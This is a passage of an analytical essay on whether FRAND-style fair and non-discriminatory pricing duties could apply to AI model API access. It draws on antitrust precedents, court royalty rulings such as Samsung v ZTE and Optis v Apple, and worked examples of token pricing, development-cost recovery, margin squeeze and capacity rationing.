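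In the American case, Google agreed in 2010 to buy ITA Software for $700 million. Travel sites such as Kayak and Orbitz relied on ITA's main product, QPX, to search for airfares and seats. Google planned its own flight search service, and the US Justice Department feared that after the merger Google would let QPX deteriorate or refuse to license it to these sites. The department sued in April 2011 and proposed a settlement at the same time.

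Under the consent decree, which a federal court approved that October, Google could complete the purchase but had to honour existing QPX licences and keep offering the software to travel sites on commercially reasonable terms. Disagreements over fees could go to arbitration. To prevent Google from making a licence worthless, the decree also required it to spend about as much on developing QPX as ITA had, and to offer the sites a faster search product that ITA was still working on. Google also had to keep the sites' confidential information away from employees who could use it to compete with them.

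These terms make ITA a closer precedent for AI models than Microsoft's protocols. Microsoft had to hand over technical documents, whereas the travel sites needed Google, which was about to compete with them, to keep providing software that could answer queries about changing fares. An order that fixed only the fee would have left Google free to underfund the product. But the decree lasted only five years. In April 2018, about eighteen months after it expired, Google closed QPX Express, a self-service version for smaller developers.

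Either remedy would be hard to obtain against a model provider today. Microsoft had more than 90 percent of the market for PC operating systems, while even the higher estimate of Anthropic's share is below the level of about half at which EU courts generally presume dominance. A refusal to supply normally counts as abuse only if competitors can't do without the product, which is difficult to show while customers can choose among three leading providers. A duty to supply is even harder to establish under American law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court stressed that even a monopolist usually has no duty to deal with its rivals. A merger remedy avoids most of these problems but is available only when companies merge.

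### The four routes for models

Ramzanali and Rajan list four ways to make American model providers treat their customers alike. Congress could pass a statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, could issue a rule against unfair methods of competition. Injured companies or public authorities could ask for equal treatment as a remedy in antitrust lawsuits. Or the providers could make a voluntary pledge, individually or through an association.

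Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a statute because it could cover the whole sector. Their proposal would apply to model providers in general, whereas the DMA, like an earlier American bill on large platforms, depends on officials designating particular companies. A general rule avoids years of argument over which companies are powerful enough to regulate, but it risks covering small providers that lack the power to exploit their customers. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that states might act if Congress doesn't, as California did with its 2018 net neutrality law.

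An FTC rule wouldn't need a new law, but Ramzanali and Rajan expect it to end up in court. That seems right, since in 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down the agency's ban on non-compete agreements, which relied on the same power, before it took effect. They note that Congress could remove the doubt by defining discrimination between API customers as unfair competition, though that would require a new law.

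Litigation is slow and expensive, and its results apply to one defendant at a time, which Ramzanali and Rajan call a "whack-a-mole" approach. If a court ordered Anthropic to serve a coding startup on equal terms, OpenAI and Google would still be free to turn it away. But a court would have evidence about what the company did, whereas legislators would have to write a rule for conduct that has so far come to light in only a few cases. In a market this young, that is a stronger argument for litigation than Ramzanali and Rajan allow.

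They favor a voluntary pledge least, because companies have little reason to limit themselves without political pressure, and self-regulation often fails to uncover violations. A pledge can still have legal force. In 1994 National Semiconductor told a standards body that it would license its technology for connecting computers at different speeds for a single payment of $1,000. A later owner of the patents, Negotiated Data Solutions, demanded much more. In 2008 the FTC treated this as unfair competition, and the company agreed in a settlement to let manufacturers license the technology on the original terms. So a promise that is specific enough can bind even a company that didn't make it. But National Semiconductor made its promise while trying to get its technology into a standard, and a model provider has no such incentive.

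### What a provider could get for a pledge

Someone would have to offer providers something else of value. None of the main proposals for models describes such an exchange in detail, so the possibilities below are largely inferred from other fields.

A government could make a FRAND-style pledge a condition of its contracts, so that a provider that wanted to supply ministries would also have to offer the same model to businesses on fair and equal terms. This would work best if the government was a large customer and could credibly buy from someone else. The government would also have to decide who could enforce the pledge. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered agreements in which drug makers accept price limits for certain clinics and hospitals as a condition of having Medicaid cover their drugs. A county that ran such facilities said it had been overcharged,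 but the Court held that it couldn't sue under the agreements because they merely repeated duties in a statute that gave it no right to sue. A startup might likewise be unable to sue unless the contract or a statute gave it a right to enforce the pledge. ETSI's choice of French law gave phone makers such a right almost incidentally.

Support for computing infrastructure may be a better bargain, because providers often lack the capacity to serve everyone. A government that supplied land, electricity or chips could require the provider to keep part of the new capacity for independent developers. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a November 2025 article about a similar exchange, in which Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, discusses what the public should expect if Washington supported OpenAI's infrastructure. But companies with plenty of private money can decline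 the support and avoid the duty, so it might bind a struggling provider but not the strongest one.

The ITA decree is a precedent for attaching such a duty to merger clearance. If a leading provider wanted to buy a popular coding tool, an authority could approve the purchase on condition that the tool's competitors kept their access to the provider's models. But companies can often get what they want without a conventional merger. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf never went through. Google instead paid $2.4 billion for rights to Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive and other staff, and Cognition bought the rest. Ramzanali and Rajan describe such hiring and licensing deals as a way to avoid scrutiny of acquisitions. Authorities would have to review them as mergers before they could demand much in return for approval.

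Customers might be willing to pay for a pledge. The Windsurf affair alarmed startups that depended on one provider, and they would value a contract that guaranteed equal treatment and a long notice period. A provider with spare capacity and a small market share could offer such terms to win business from the leaders. The leaders have less reason to offer them, particularly when they have no spare capacity and their own coding tools compete with these startups for users.

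## How courts set a reasonable royalty

An AI provider that made a FRAND commitment would have to know what price it allowed. The commitment doesn't name one, so courts have developed methods for setting it. They imagine the deal that two reasonable companies would have made, then estimate its price from licences that real companies have signed or by dividing up a total royalty for the whole standard. These methods are fairly good at identifying excessive demands but much less good at settling on a number. In spring 2026, courts in London, Chongqing and Munich considered a licence between the same two companies and set figures equivalent to about $78 million, $122 million and $128 million a year.

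### The imagined negotiation

The willing licensor and willing licensee in the definition of FRAND are imaginary, and the real parties may not be willing. In *Samsung v. ZTE*, a High Court decision on a FRAND price, Meade (2026) followed earlier English rulings that treat the pair as an ideal. Unlike real companies, which negotiate as hard as they can, the imagined pair never threaten or stall. A judge can therefore find that a licence was too cheap or too expensive without finding that anyone behaved improperly.

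The royalty should reflect what the technology is worth to phone makers in general, though some facts about the particular licensee matter too. Apple can charge a lot for an iPhone for reasons that have little to do with 4G, so the English Court of Appeal thought Apple's royalty should be an amount per phone rather than a percentage of the phone's price.

An early American example is *Microsoft v. Motorola*. In 2010 Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25 percent of the price of each product that used its patents on the H.264 video standard, and another 2.25 percent for its Wi-Fi patents. Together, the two royalties would have been $9 on a $200 Xbox. In April 2013, after a trial in Seattle, Judge James Robart set the rates at 0.555 cents for the video patents and 3.471 cents for the Wi-Fi patents, or about 4 cents per Xbox.

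Robart asked what the patents contributed to the standards and to Microsoft's products, and what Microsoft would owe if every other patent owner charged on the same scale. He relied mainly on patent pools for actual prices. The Wi-Fi rate was an average of three figures: one from a pool, one from a chipmaker's evidence about royalties, and one from an old valuation that consultants had prepared for Motorola. He gave the rate to a thousandth of a cent, which is more precise than this evidence could support. Robart also held that a reasonable rate for the video patents could be anywhere from 0.555 to 16.389 cents, an almost thirtyfold range. But even the highest rates he considered reasonable for the two sets of patents add up to about 36 cents, and Motorola had asked for $9.

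### From an old licence to a new price

The best evidence of what willing parties would agree on is usually a comparable licence, an existing licence for the same or similar patents. A court can rarely just copy its price. Many licences are for a lump sum, so the court first works out what the licensee paid per phone ("unpacking"), then applies that rate to the new licensee's sales ("repacking").

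Suppose a phone maker paid $60 million for a licence covering 150 million phones it expected to sell and 50 million it had already sold without permission. Spread evenly, that comes to 30 cents a phone. But a patent owner in a hurry may accept much less for past sales, and the contract may not mention the discount. If the discount was 80 percent, the 50 million old phones count as only 10 million, and the full rate works out to 37.5 cents a phone. A new licensee with 400 million phones would then owe $150 million instead of $120 million.

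The court may have to make several more adjustments. The owner's portfolio may have grown or shrunk since the old licence, or the new licensee may sell more of its phones in poorer countries, where royalties are often lower. If the old licensee also owned essential patents, the two companies may have licensed each other, in which case the payment reflects only the difference in value between their portfolios. One side may also have accepted a worse price because it was desperate for a deal.

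All of these problems came up in a London case between Samsung and ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. ZTE had licensed its patents to Samsung in 2021. That agreement ended in December 2023, and the companies agreed that they should renew it but not on the price. Both own essential patents, but Samsung sells so many more phones that it would clearly be the one to pay. Samsung offered no more than $200 million, while ZTE wanted $731 million.

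Samsung relied on ZTE's 2021 licence with Samsung and its 2020 licence with Apple. ZTE preferred licences under which Samsung had paid Ericsson, Nokia and InterDigital. Meade rejected ZTE's choices because those companies' patents were very different from ZTE's, and because the companies were experienced litigants and Samsung had very probably paid them a good deal more than the technology was worth to avoid injunctions. Meade also couldn't find a going rate in Samsung's licences with five other companies because the rates varied so much.

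ZTE's own licences had the opposite fault. American sanctions had all but ended its phone business, and it had told both Samsung and Apple at the start of talks that it would take a lower price to get cash quickly. It also had little experience of selling licences and faced two of the toughest licensing teams in the industry. Meade still thought these licences were the right place to start, because they covered ZTE's patents. He used only the Apple licence, which covered 5G in full and was less distorted by the pressure on ZTE.

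Meade then estimated how much more a willing buyer would have paid. In his view, ZTE had given up 12.5 percent because this was one of its first licences, and another 5 percent because it wasn't ready to negotiate over 5G. On those figures, Apple paid 82.5 percent of the proper price, so the proper price was about 21 percent higher than what it paid. He also found that ZTE had in effect discounted past sales by 80 percent.

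Smaller choices also affected the result. For phones sold in emerging markets, Samsung wanted to halve the rate and ZTE wanted to cut it by 30 percent. Meade accepted Samsung's figure because data on phone prices supported it. The parties barely mentioned whether to count expired patents when comparing portfolios, but Meade found that this made a difference of about $8 million and decided the question himself. He applied 5 percent interest to unpaid past sales. For each 5G phone, he attributed half of the value to 5G, 40 percent to 4G and 5 percent each to 3G and 2G.

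The result was $392 million. Meade tried various discounts in a spreadsheet the parties had prepared, partly to see whether the total seemed fair, and acknowledged that some of the adjustments were subjective. Nobody outside the case can redo the calculation, because the public version of the judgment leaves out what Apple paid.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Competing Global FRAND Determinations* places the London figure somewhat closer to Samsung's position than to ZTE's. But ZTE's offer was for six years, according to the patent news site ip fray's *Munich I Regional Court judgment says ZTE could have demanded up to* (2026), whereas the London licence was for five. Five years of ZTE's offer would cost about $609 million, and the London figure is almost halfway between that and $200 million.

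### The top-down calculation

The top-down method needs no comparable licence, at least in principle. It begins with the share of a phone's price that all the owners of essential patents should receive together, which lawyers call the total royalty burden, and gives each owner a part of it:

**royalty per device = total royalty burden × device price × owner's share of the essential patents**

If the total royalty burden on a $300 phone is 10 percent, all the patent owners together get $30, and an owner with 2 percent of the essential patents gets 60 cents. The method appeals to phone makers because it stops dozens of patent owners from charging rates that each look modest but together would be ruinous.

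The total royalty burden is hard to establish reliably. Some courts have used public statements by patent owners and manufacturers, who all have an interest in the figure. A court can also infer the burden from comparable licences, but then the top-down method depends on the evidence it was supposed to replace. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court adopted a burden of 5 percent, an American court arrived at 6 to 10 percent for 4G, and the court in Chongqing used 4.3 to 5.3 percent for 5G. English judges have mostly set a royalty first and then calculated the burden it implies, which was 8.8 percent in one decision and not much more than 1 percent in another.

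The owner's share is uncertain too, since many patents that companies declare essential are not. The phone price used in the calculation is also open to argument. A total royalty of 8 percent on a $1,000 phone is $80, but the camera and the brand account for much of that price, so some companies cap the price used. If the cap is $200, the patent owners divide $16 among them.

ZTE asked Meade to use the method as a check on the comparables, arguing that the licences Samsung preferred implied an unbelievably low burden. Meade accepted that the check could expose an absurd result. If a company's preferred licence implied that all the patents in a phone were worth 0.3 percent of its price, that might be a reason to reject the licence. But ZTE's expert conceded that the answer depended heavily on ZTE's share of the patents and on the cap. If ZTE had half as many patents as the expert assumed and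 a $200 cap applied, every implied burden would be four times as high. Meade concluded that the check couldn't help him choose between the licences.

### Three results for Samsung and ZTE

The other two courts gave the top-down method a much larger role. On the same day as the London ruling, the court in Chongqing found that ZTE's offer of $731 million for six years was FRAND (Comparative Patent Remedies, *As Many as Three Incompatible FRAND Judgments Before Breakfast*, 2026). The Munich court had granted ZTE an injunction against Samsung the day before (Schulze, *UK judge Meade determines FRAND rate of $392m in Samsung vs ZTE*, 2026). The Munich court's written reasons followed within days and include its own calculation.

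Munich assumed an average price of $170 for phones and tablets, although Samsung's devices cost more. As an illustration, at that price a total burden of 8 percent would give all the patent owners together $13.60 per device, and an owner with a 5.7 percent share would get about 77 cents. The court's own total for 2024 to 2028 was $1.1 billion. According to ip fray, it then made these adjustments:

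1. It took off 30 percent because Samsung buys on such a large scale, and added 10 percent because of the way Samsung had negotiated. That left $860 million. (The rounded total of $1.1 billion would give $847 million, so the exact total must have been slightly higher.)
2. It deducted $134 million for the patents that Samsung would license to ZTE in return. The result, $726 million, was the middle of the court's FRAND range.
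3. It set the upper limit 10 percent above the middle, at $798.6 million. The margin was this small partly because Samsung had already paid ZTE $277 million in advance.

ZTE's offer was well below the limit, so Samsung couldn't use the FRAND commitment to block the injunction. The court didn't need to decide anything more, but it also proposed that the companies settle for $640 million. In setting this lower figure, it allowed for the risk that the London court was right about two disputed points in the 2021 agreement. It also valued Samsung's patents at 20 percent less, which by itself would have raised the payment.

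| Court | Main method | Figure | Term | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | one adjusted licence | $392 million | 5 years | $78 million |
| Chongqing | top-down | $731 million, ZTE's offer | 6 years | $122 million |
| Munich | top-down | $640 million, proposed settlement | 5 years | $128 million |

The annual figures are useful for comparison, but the three courts were answering slightly different questions. Meade was looking for a single price. The Chongqing court accepted an offer, but a lower one might also have been fair. The Munich court's own estimate, before it allowed for the contract dispute, was $726 million, or about $145 million a year.

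Much of the gap comes from how each court treated ZTE's earlier licences. Meade started from a price that ZTE had accepted when it was short of cash, and tried to adjust for that. The Munich court refused to start from that price. It called the 2021 agreement an atypical first licence and warned that if such terms counted as evidence, an inexperienced company that once signed a bad deal could be held to it permanently.

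The gap between the two approaches depends on the size of Meade's correction. Without the 21 percent he added at the end, his result would have been about $324 million. To reach Munich's $640 million the same way, he would have had to find that ZTE gave Apple a discount of roughly 49 percent, rather than 17.5 percent, on top of the discount on past sales. That would be a very large correction to make by judgement, and Meade himself thought a licence needing such a correction was hardly worth using. Munich's approach also involves guesswork. Using a price of $400, the cap ZTE proposed, and changing nothing else would have more than doubled the royalty per device. Munich's volume discount took off about $330 million, not much less than London's whole award.

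Part of the gap between the courts comes from a disagreement over how to read a contract, not over royalty rates. The companies disagreed about how far the 2021 agreement had covered 5G. They also disagreed about 2024, a year in which ZTE had promised not to sue. Samsung said it had already paid for that year, while ZTE said payment was only postponed. Meade agreed with Samsung on both points, which left less for Samsung to pay for. If the London licence ran from 2024, as Munich's did, the $392 million was the price of only about four years, or $98 million a year.

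### How $56 million became $502 million

Courts that hear the same evidence can set very different royalties. Optis, an American company that owns patents essential to 4G, sued Apple in London in 2019. By 2026, lower courts had set two royalties in the case, one almost nine times the other, and the UK Supreme Court had rejected both.

The trial judge in *Optis v Apple*, Marcus Smith, rejected the calculations of both sides' accountants in 2023 and made his own. He averaged what Apple had paid under its licences with other patent owners to estimate a yearly price for all the essential patents, and gave Optis 0.38 percent of it, or $5.13 million a year. These figures imply a total of $1.35 billion a year for all the owners, according to Comparative Patent Remedies' *Some Thoughts on Optis v Apple* (2023). Kluwer Patent Blog's *Optis v Apple* (2023) reports that Apple owed Optis $56.43 million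 plus interest, made up of $30.78 million for six past years and $25.65 million for five future ones.

In May 2025 the Court of Appeal replaced this with 15 cents per phone, or $502 million plus interest for the years 2013 to 2027. Lord Justice Birss, whose reasoning Meade quotes, considered rates of 10, 15 and 20 cents. He thought 20 cents was too much because, with Optis's share at 0.38 percent, it would mean more than $50 per phone for all the patent owners together, about 8 percent of the price of a typical older iPhone. He thought 10 cents was too far below what Google had agreed to pay Optis, so he chose 15. The award implies more than 3.3 billion phones, so each step of five cents was worth about $167 million.

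*Back to First Principles* (Raynor, 2025) called the decision awarding Optis $502 million for a patent license to Apple arguably the most significant British FRAND decision since *Unwired Planet v Huawei*. The Supreme Court overturned it nineteen months later, on December 2, 2026, and sent the case back to the High Court for a new calculation, an outcome Lord Leggatt called "unappealing" (Claims Journal, *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis*, 2026).

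The Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Appeal that the trial judge shouldn't have averaged good and bad comparables. Suppose that three sound licences imply rates of 10, 11 and 12 cents, and that a phone maker signed a fourth at 60 cents because the patent owner was withholding chips it urgently needed. The first three average 11 cents, but all four average about 23. Averaging helps when errors are random, because the high and low ones tend to cancel out. Here the fourth rate is too high for a known reason, and nothing suggests that another licence is too low by the same amount.

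The example resembles Apple's licence from Qualcomm. Qualcomm had refused to supply 5G chips for iPhones that were about to go on sale unless Apple accepted its terms. Smith recognised that the resulting fee wasn't FRAND and that including it made an enormous difference. But he replaced it with another figure rather than leaving it out, and the Supreme Court found that figure completely arbitrary, as Comparative Patent Remedies' *The U.K. Supreme Court’s Decision in Optis v. Apple* (2026) recounts. The justices also thought most of Apple's other licences were unreliable, because Apple's way of negotiating tended to produce low prices.

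The Supreme Court held that the Court of Appeal, which had avoided averaging, was also wrong to rely on the Google licence. The trial judge had considered using that licence because a company as large as Google could presumably protect its own interests. The justices replied that Google sells far fewer phones than Apple and that litigation is expensive. If a licence is worth $10 million and fighting over it would cost $15 million, even a rich company may sensibly pay $20 million. Most of Optis's other licensees were small companies with little bargaining power, and Optis had signed those licences partly to create evidence for its case against Apple.

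Birss's stated reason for rejecting 10 cents is much weaker without the Google licence. At that rate Apple would owe about $335 million for the whole period. It might owe less, because the Supreme Court also held that the Court of Appeal was wrong to disregard the usual six-year time limit on claims by including sales back to 2013. Comparative Patent Remedies predicts that the new figure will fall between the two earlier ones, which are $446 million apart.

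The justices also rejected the Court of Appeal's rule that, if several rates were all FRAND, the patent owner was entitled to the highest. Meade had discussed this rule in *Samsung v. ZTE*, but it made no real difference to his result, because ZTE hadn't relied on it for any of the important figures. He also chose one good licence over a mixture of better and worse ones, which fits the Supreme Court's reasoning. The new ruling therefore doesn't obviously undermine his $392 million figure.

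### Whether the system works

These cases are a poor sample of FRAND licensing. When Meade began his judgment, English courts had set the terms of only three FRAND licences since 2017. Linklaters' *Samsung v ZTE* counts his as the fourth, and the first in which the two companies licensed each other. Two other companies settled after trial but before judgment. Given how much money 5G licensing brings in, companies evidently sign most of their licences without asking a judge to set the price.

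Defenders of the system can argue that occasional rulings also influence negotiations that never reach court. A patent owner has little reason to ask for 2.25 percent of the price of an Xbox if the other side knows that a court may award a few cents. Phone makers also gain little by offering almost nothing if a court will make them pay in full with interest. The licensing experts for Samsung and ZTE agreed that companies sincerely work within the FRAND framework when they negotiate. This is useful evidence from people who know the industry, but it doesn't establish whether the resulting prices are right. The experts also described negotiations in which neither side knows enough and one usually has the stronger position, and Meade concluded that companies sometimes make bad deals.

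The discipline also depends on the parties being able to predict what a court would do. If every court would set a price near $100 million a year, Samsung and ZTE would have had little to argue about. With $78 million available in one country and more than $120 million in two others, each had reason to keep litigating where it expected to do best. Meade, echoing an appeal judge, described the many lawsuits as the symptom of "a dysfunctional system" and blamed ETSI's rules for providing no way to resolve disputes. His ruling didn't resolve this dispute. Samsung had promised to accept the terms he set, but ZTE had not, according to the High Court's press summary, *Samsung v. ZTE* (2026).

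The royalty depends on which court sets it, as critics say, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. Three courts using different methods reached figures within a factor of two of one another, whereas Motorola had asked for more than 200 times what it got. *Optis* is more worrying. Two English courts differed by a factor of nine over the same patents and buyer, mostly because they disagreed about which licences to trust.

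That problem is hard to avoid, because companies negotiate licences based on what they expect a court to award, and courts then treat those licences as evidence of a fair price. Any settlement between Samsung and ZTE would probably reflect the three rulings, the injunction in Germany and the cost of further litigation. In a few years, another phone maker may present that settlement in court as a comparable licence.

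## What a reasonable price for model access would be

A court that had to set a fair price for GPT-6.2 Astra could start from OpenAI's public price list, whereas patent owners rarely publish one. The court could easily find out what an ordinary customer pays, but deciding whether that price is reasonable would be much harder, because OpenAI had no obligation to set a reasonable price and because a provider spends much of a model's cost before any customer uses it.

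### Why identical prices produce different bills

Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for their best generally available models, so each company's price looks like an excellent comparable for the other's.

The bills can still differ a lot. Suppose a law firm sends 300,000 tokens of documents and gets back a 10,000-token answer. Anthropic charges its ordinary rates for requests of any length, so the firm pays $2.80. OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a listing in a software directory. The firm would pay OpenAI $5.40 for the same request.

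Caching matters even more for coding tools, which send a model the same code repeatedly. Anthropic can store text that Fable 5.2 has already processed and charge $0.20 per million tokens to read it again, instead of $8. If a programmer's tool sends 10 million input tokens a month, 9 million of them repeats, and receives 200,000 output tokens, the bill is about $20 with caching and $88 without. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same job, and OpenAI advertises that GPT-6.2 needs fewer output tokens than its predecessors on demanding tasks. A court would have to compare the cost of finished work, which depends on what each customer does.

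Large customers often don't pay the list price. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, and Google offers enterprise customers discounts based on usage. Anthropic can also make private offers to customers who buy Claude through Amazon's cloud marketplace. Amazon then bills them in units that always cost one cent, and a discount reduces the number of units. A customer with $10,000 of usage and a 20 percent discount pays for 800,000 units instead of a million, so the price per unit doesn't show the discount. Free credits and temporary promotions make prices even harder to compare.

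A court could order the provider to disclose its contracts, and would then have far more of them to compare than judges have in patent cases. Besanson reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers by spring 2026, whereas the London court priced ZTE's patents from a single licence. With that many contracts, an expert could estimate the usual discount for a customer of a given size quite well. But this would only show whether one customer paid more than similar customers. A provider with enough market power could overcharge all of them by the same amount.

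Prices from other sellers would be better evidence of a reasonable price if the sellers were independent, but many aren't. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the comparison site ModelIndex.ai, lists eight offers for the model, but OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft all charge the same $8 and $40 for the global service. Amazon and Microsoft are reselling OpenAI's model, so their prices provide almost no evidence beyond OpenAI's own.

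Anthropic and OpenAI set their prices separately, but each knows what the other charges. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, days after Anthropic had chosen the same prices for Fable 5.1. The news site Forkast called this a calculated way to avoid a price war while both companies prepared to go public. If so, neither price is good evidence of what competition would produce. But in November Anthropic cut its prices by 20 percent and OpenAI matched the cut eight days later, as one would expect if they were competing for customers. A court couldn't tell from the price lists alone whether the companies were competing or avoiding a price war.

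### Why the top-down method has nothing to divide

The top-down method divides a total royalty among dozens of patent owners. A coding tool that runs on Claude doesn't also need permission from OpenAI or Google, so Anthropic would receive the whole royalty and there would be no need to divide it.

A court could still cap the price of model access at, say, 30 percent of an application's revenue, but it would have no obvious reason to choose 30 percent over 15 or 60. If an application splits its requests between Claude and Gemini, each provider already bills for its own share.

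In *What's FRAND Got to Do With It*, Taffet and Carroll (2024) similarly expect patent licensing to offer "minimal guidance" for digital platforms in general. They argue that patent law has established ways to value a patent, but a platform's value comes from many investments that are hard to separate. They also doubt that a court could find truly comparable firms, since some platforms are independent companies and others are small parts of much larger ones. Anthropic and Google's Gemini business differ in this way. Part of their argument applies less to an API, because it concerns platforms that have to attract two groups of users at once, such as buyers and sellers.

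### How much development cost each request should carry

The European Commission's decision on Google's search data based the price on the cost of sharing the data and normally left out the cost of collecting it. The same rule for models would set the price near the cost of running them, excluding development. This makes sense for a by-product like search data, but API access is much more of a by-product for some providers than for others. Besanson estimated in April 2026 that business and API customers brought in about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, while the API brought in about a third of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's API customers paid nothing towards development, the company could hardly afford to build its next model.

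A cost-based price therefore has to include some development cost, and the amount per token depends heavily on how many tokens the provider processes. Suppose a provider spends $1 to process a million tokens and has to recover $6 billion of development cost in a year. If it processes 2,000 trillion tokens that year, development adds $3 per million tokens, for a full cost of $4. If it processes only 1,000 trillion, development adds $6 per million, for a full cost of $7.

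A regulator would have to predict this volume before setting the price, even though the price affects the volume. If it set the price at $7 and some customers left, so that the provider processed only 750 trillion tokens, the full cost would rise to $9, and raising the price to match would drive away more customers. If it instead started with an optimistic forecast and set the price at $4, the lower price might attract enough customers to make the forecast correct.

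First-party products make this harder, because they use the same model. Suppose the invented provider processes 2,000 trillion tokens, half for API customers and half for its own chatbot and coding tool. At least three ways to divide the $6 billion are defensible:

| Who pays for development | Development cost per million API tokens | API price per million |
|---|---|---|
| All users equally | $3 | $4 |
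| API customers only | $6 | $7 |
| Users of first-party products only | $0 | $1 |

The provider would presumably argue for $7 and an independent coding startup for $1. Accountants can check for double counting, but they can't determine the correct share, because the provider spent the money on one model that serves everyone.

The regulator would also have to choose how long the provider has to recover its costs. The price would fall from $4 to $2.50 if the provider had two years instead of one, at 2,000 trillion tokens a year. But OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its best model after 75 days. The new model probably reused much of the earlier work, so someone would have to decide how much of the old cost to assign to it. The costs of failed experiments and safety research raise the same problem.

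Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that regulators might not know a provider's costs, that those costs change quickly, and that nobody knows the right rate of return. Too high a return encourages wasteful investment, and too low a return leads to underinvestment or worse service. As an alternative, they suggested that a monopolist could propose its own prices for a regulator to approve. The regulator would not have to calculate a price, but it would still need some idea of the costs to sensibly refuse one.

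### When the finished product costs less than the model

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by looking at the gap between two prices. A margin squeeze occurs when a company sells an input to its competitors at a price so close to that of its own finished product, or so far above it, that they can't make a living in between. The usual test asks whether the company's own retail business could break even if it had to pay what competitors pay:

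**price of the finished product − price competitors pay for the input − the company's other costs per customer ≥ 0**

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider sells its coding tool for $20 a month and charges a rival $30 for the same amount of model use. The provider also spends $5 per subscriber on support and product development. Subtracting both amounts from $20 leaves −$15, so the provider fails the test. Even a rival that spent nothing on support or development would lose $10 per customer if it also charged $20.

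The provider may still be making money. If supplying the model costs it $6 per subscriber, it earns $9 from each. Its price would pass a test for predatory pricing, which checks whether prices are below cost.

The provider could pass the margin test by raising the price of its tool to $35 or by cutting what the rival pays to $15. A regulator that required only a sufficient margin would let the provider choose, and subscribers might pay for the rival's protection through the higher price.

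European law on margin squeezes developed mainly in telecommunications. In 2003 the European Commission fined Deutsche Telekom €12.6 million because competitors had to pay so much to use its local telephone lines that they couldn't match its retail prices. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2010. A year later, in *TeliaSonera*, the Court held that a margin squeeze can be unlawful even if competitors could manage without the input. This would help a coding startup that can't prove it needs Claude in particular, although the startup would still have to show that Anthropic was dominant.

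American antitrust law offers much less. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals doesn't have to leave them a profitable margin, as long as its retail price isn't predatory. An American coding startup would probably need a new statute to guarantee it such a margin.

Applying the test to real products would require data that only the providers have. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans. According to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026), OpenAI included GPT-6 Astra in several ChatGPT plans at no extra charge, some with weekly or monthly message caps. Usage varies greatly among subscribers to such plans. In the example, nine subscribers might each use $10 worth of access at API prices and a tenth might use $210 worth, which gives the average of $30. A rival could profitably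 serve the first nine at $20 a month, but it would lose $195 on the tenth. A message cap that stopped the tenth subscriber at $40 would lower the average to $13, and the provider would pass the test without changing any price.

The comparison also has to use what the rival pays after caching and negotiated discounts, because list prices could make an efficient competitor seem unable to survive when it is doing well.

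An equal-price rule wouldn't replace the margin test. A provider could charge its own coding division the same $30 it charges the rival and keep selling the tool for $20. The division would report a loss of $15 per subscriber, but the company as a whole would still make $9, because it pays the $30 to itself.

### Who gets served when the machines are full

Costs also say little about price when customers want more computing power than the provider has. Providers already charge according to how soon a customer needs the answer. TrustList's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra give these output prices:

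| Service | Multiple of the standard price | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0.5 | $20 |
| Answer within eight hours | 0.6 | $24 |
| Answer within two hours | 0.7 | $28 |
| Standard | 1 | $40 |
| Fast | 2 | $80 |
| Ultrafast, until February 28, 2027 | 3 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from March 1, 2027 | 6 | $240 |

From March, one customer may pay twelve times as much as another for the same number of tokens from the same model. Anthropic and Google also halve their prices for batch work, and Google charges about 1.8 times the standard price for priority service.

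These prices are indirect evidence that computing power was scarce in 2026. If a provider's machines are full at some hours and idle at others, it gains from giving a large discount to customers who can wait. That shows a shortage at busy times but doesn't prove that capacity is short overall. Other signs are also ambiguous. In spring 2026, developers who thought Claude Opus 4.6 had worsened suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied having done so deliberately, and Besanson notes that ordinary capacity limits could have had the same effect.

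Suppose the invented provider can process only 1,500 trillion tokens a year. Its full cost is then $5 per million tokens, but at that price customers want 2,000 trillion. If the regulator holds the price at $5, demand for 500 trillion tokens will go unmet. The provider could give everyone 75 percent of what they asked for, but customers would soon learn to ask for more than they needed. It could serve existing customers first, which would shut out new startups. Or it could decide for itself whom to serve, and it would probably favor its own coding tool.

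The provider could instead raise the price until demand fell to 1,500 trillion tokens. If that took a price of $7, access would go to the customers willing to pay the most, and the provider would collect an extra $3 billion a year. The money could pay for new machines, but it would also give the provider a reason not to build them too quickly. If "reasonable" strictly meant cost plus a modest return, the provider could not charge the extra $2, although charging it may be the fairest way to ration the service when some customers need it immediately and others can wait.

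The draft law by Ramzanali and Rajan would let a provider charge more for faster service if it offered the tiers openly and didn't discriminate unreasonably. When computing power was limited, the provider couldn't give priority to its own products, companies it had invested in or its partners. They cite a case from cloud computing rather than model access, in which the Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had pushed a startup down the queue for advanced chips to serve an AI developer it had partnered with.

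Their ban deals with the worst kind of favouritism, but it leaves open how to divide the remaining capacity. Prices alone wouldn't divide it fairly between a provider and its rivals, because when the provider's own coding tool pays a higher price, the money stays within the company. Google already sells enterprise customers provisioned throughput, which is capacity reserved for them. A FRAND-style duty could require providers to offer such reservations to competitors on published terms and to limit their own products to a declared share of capacity. Neither rule would require a regulator to determine what a token should cost.

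### Whether to regulate the price at all

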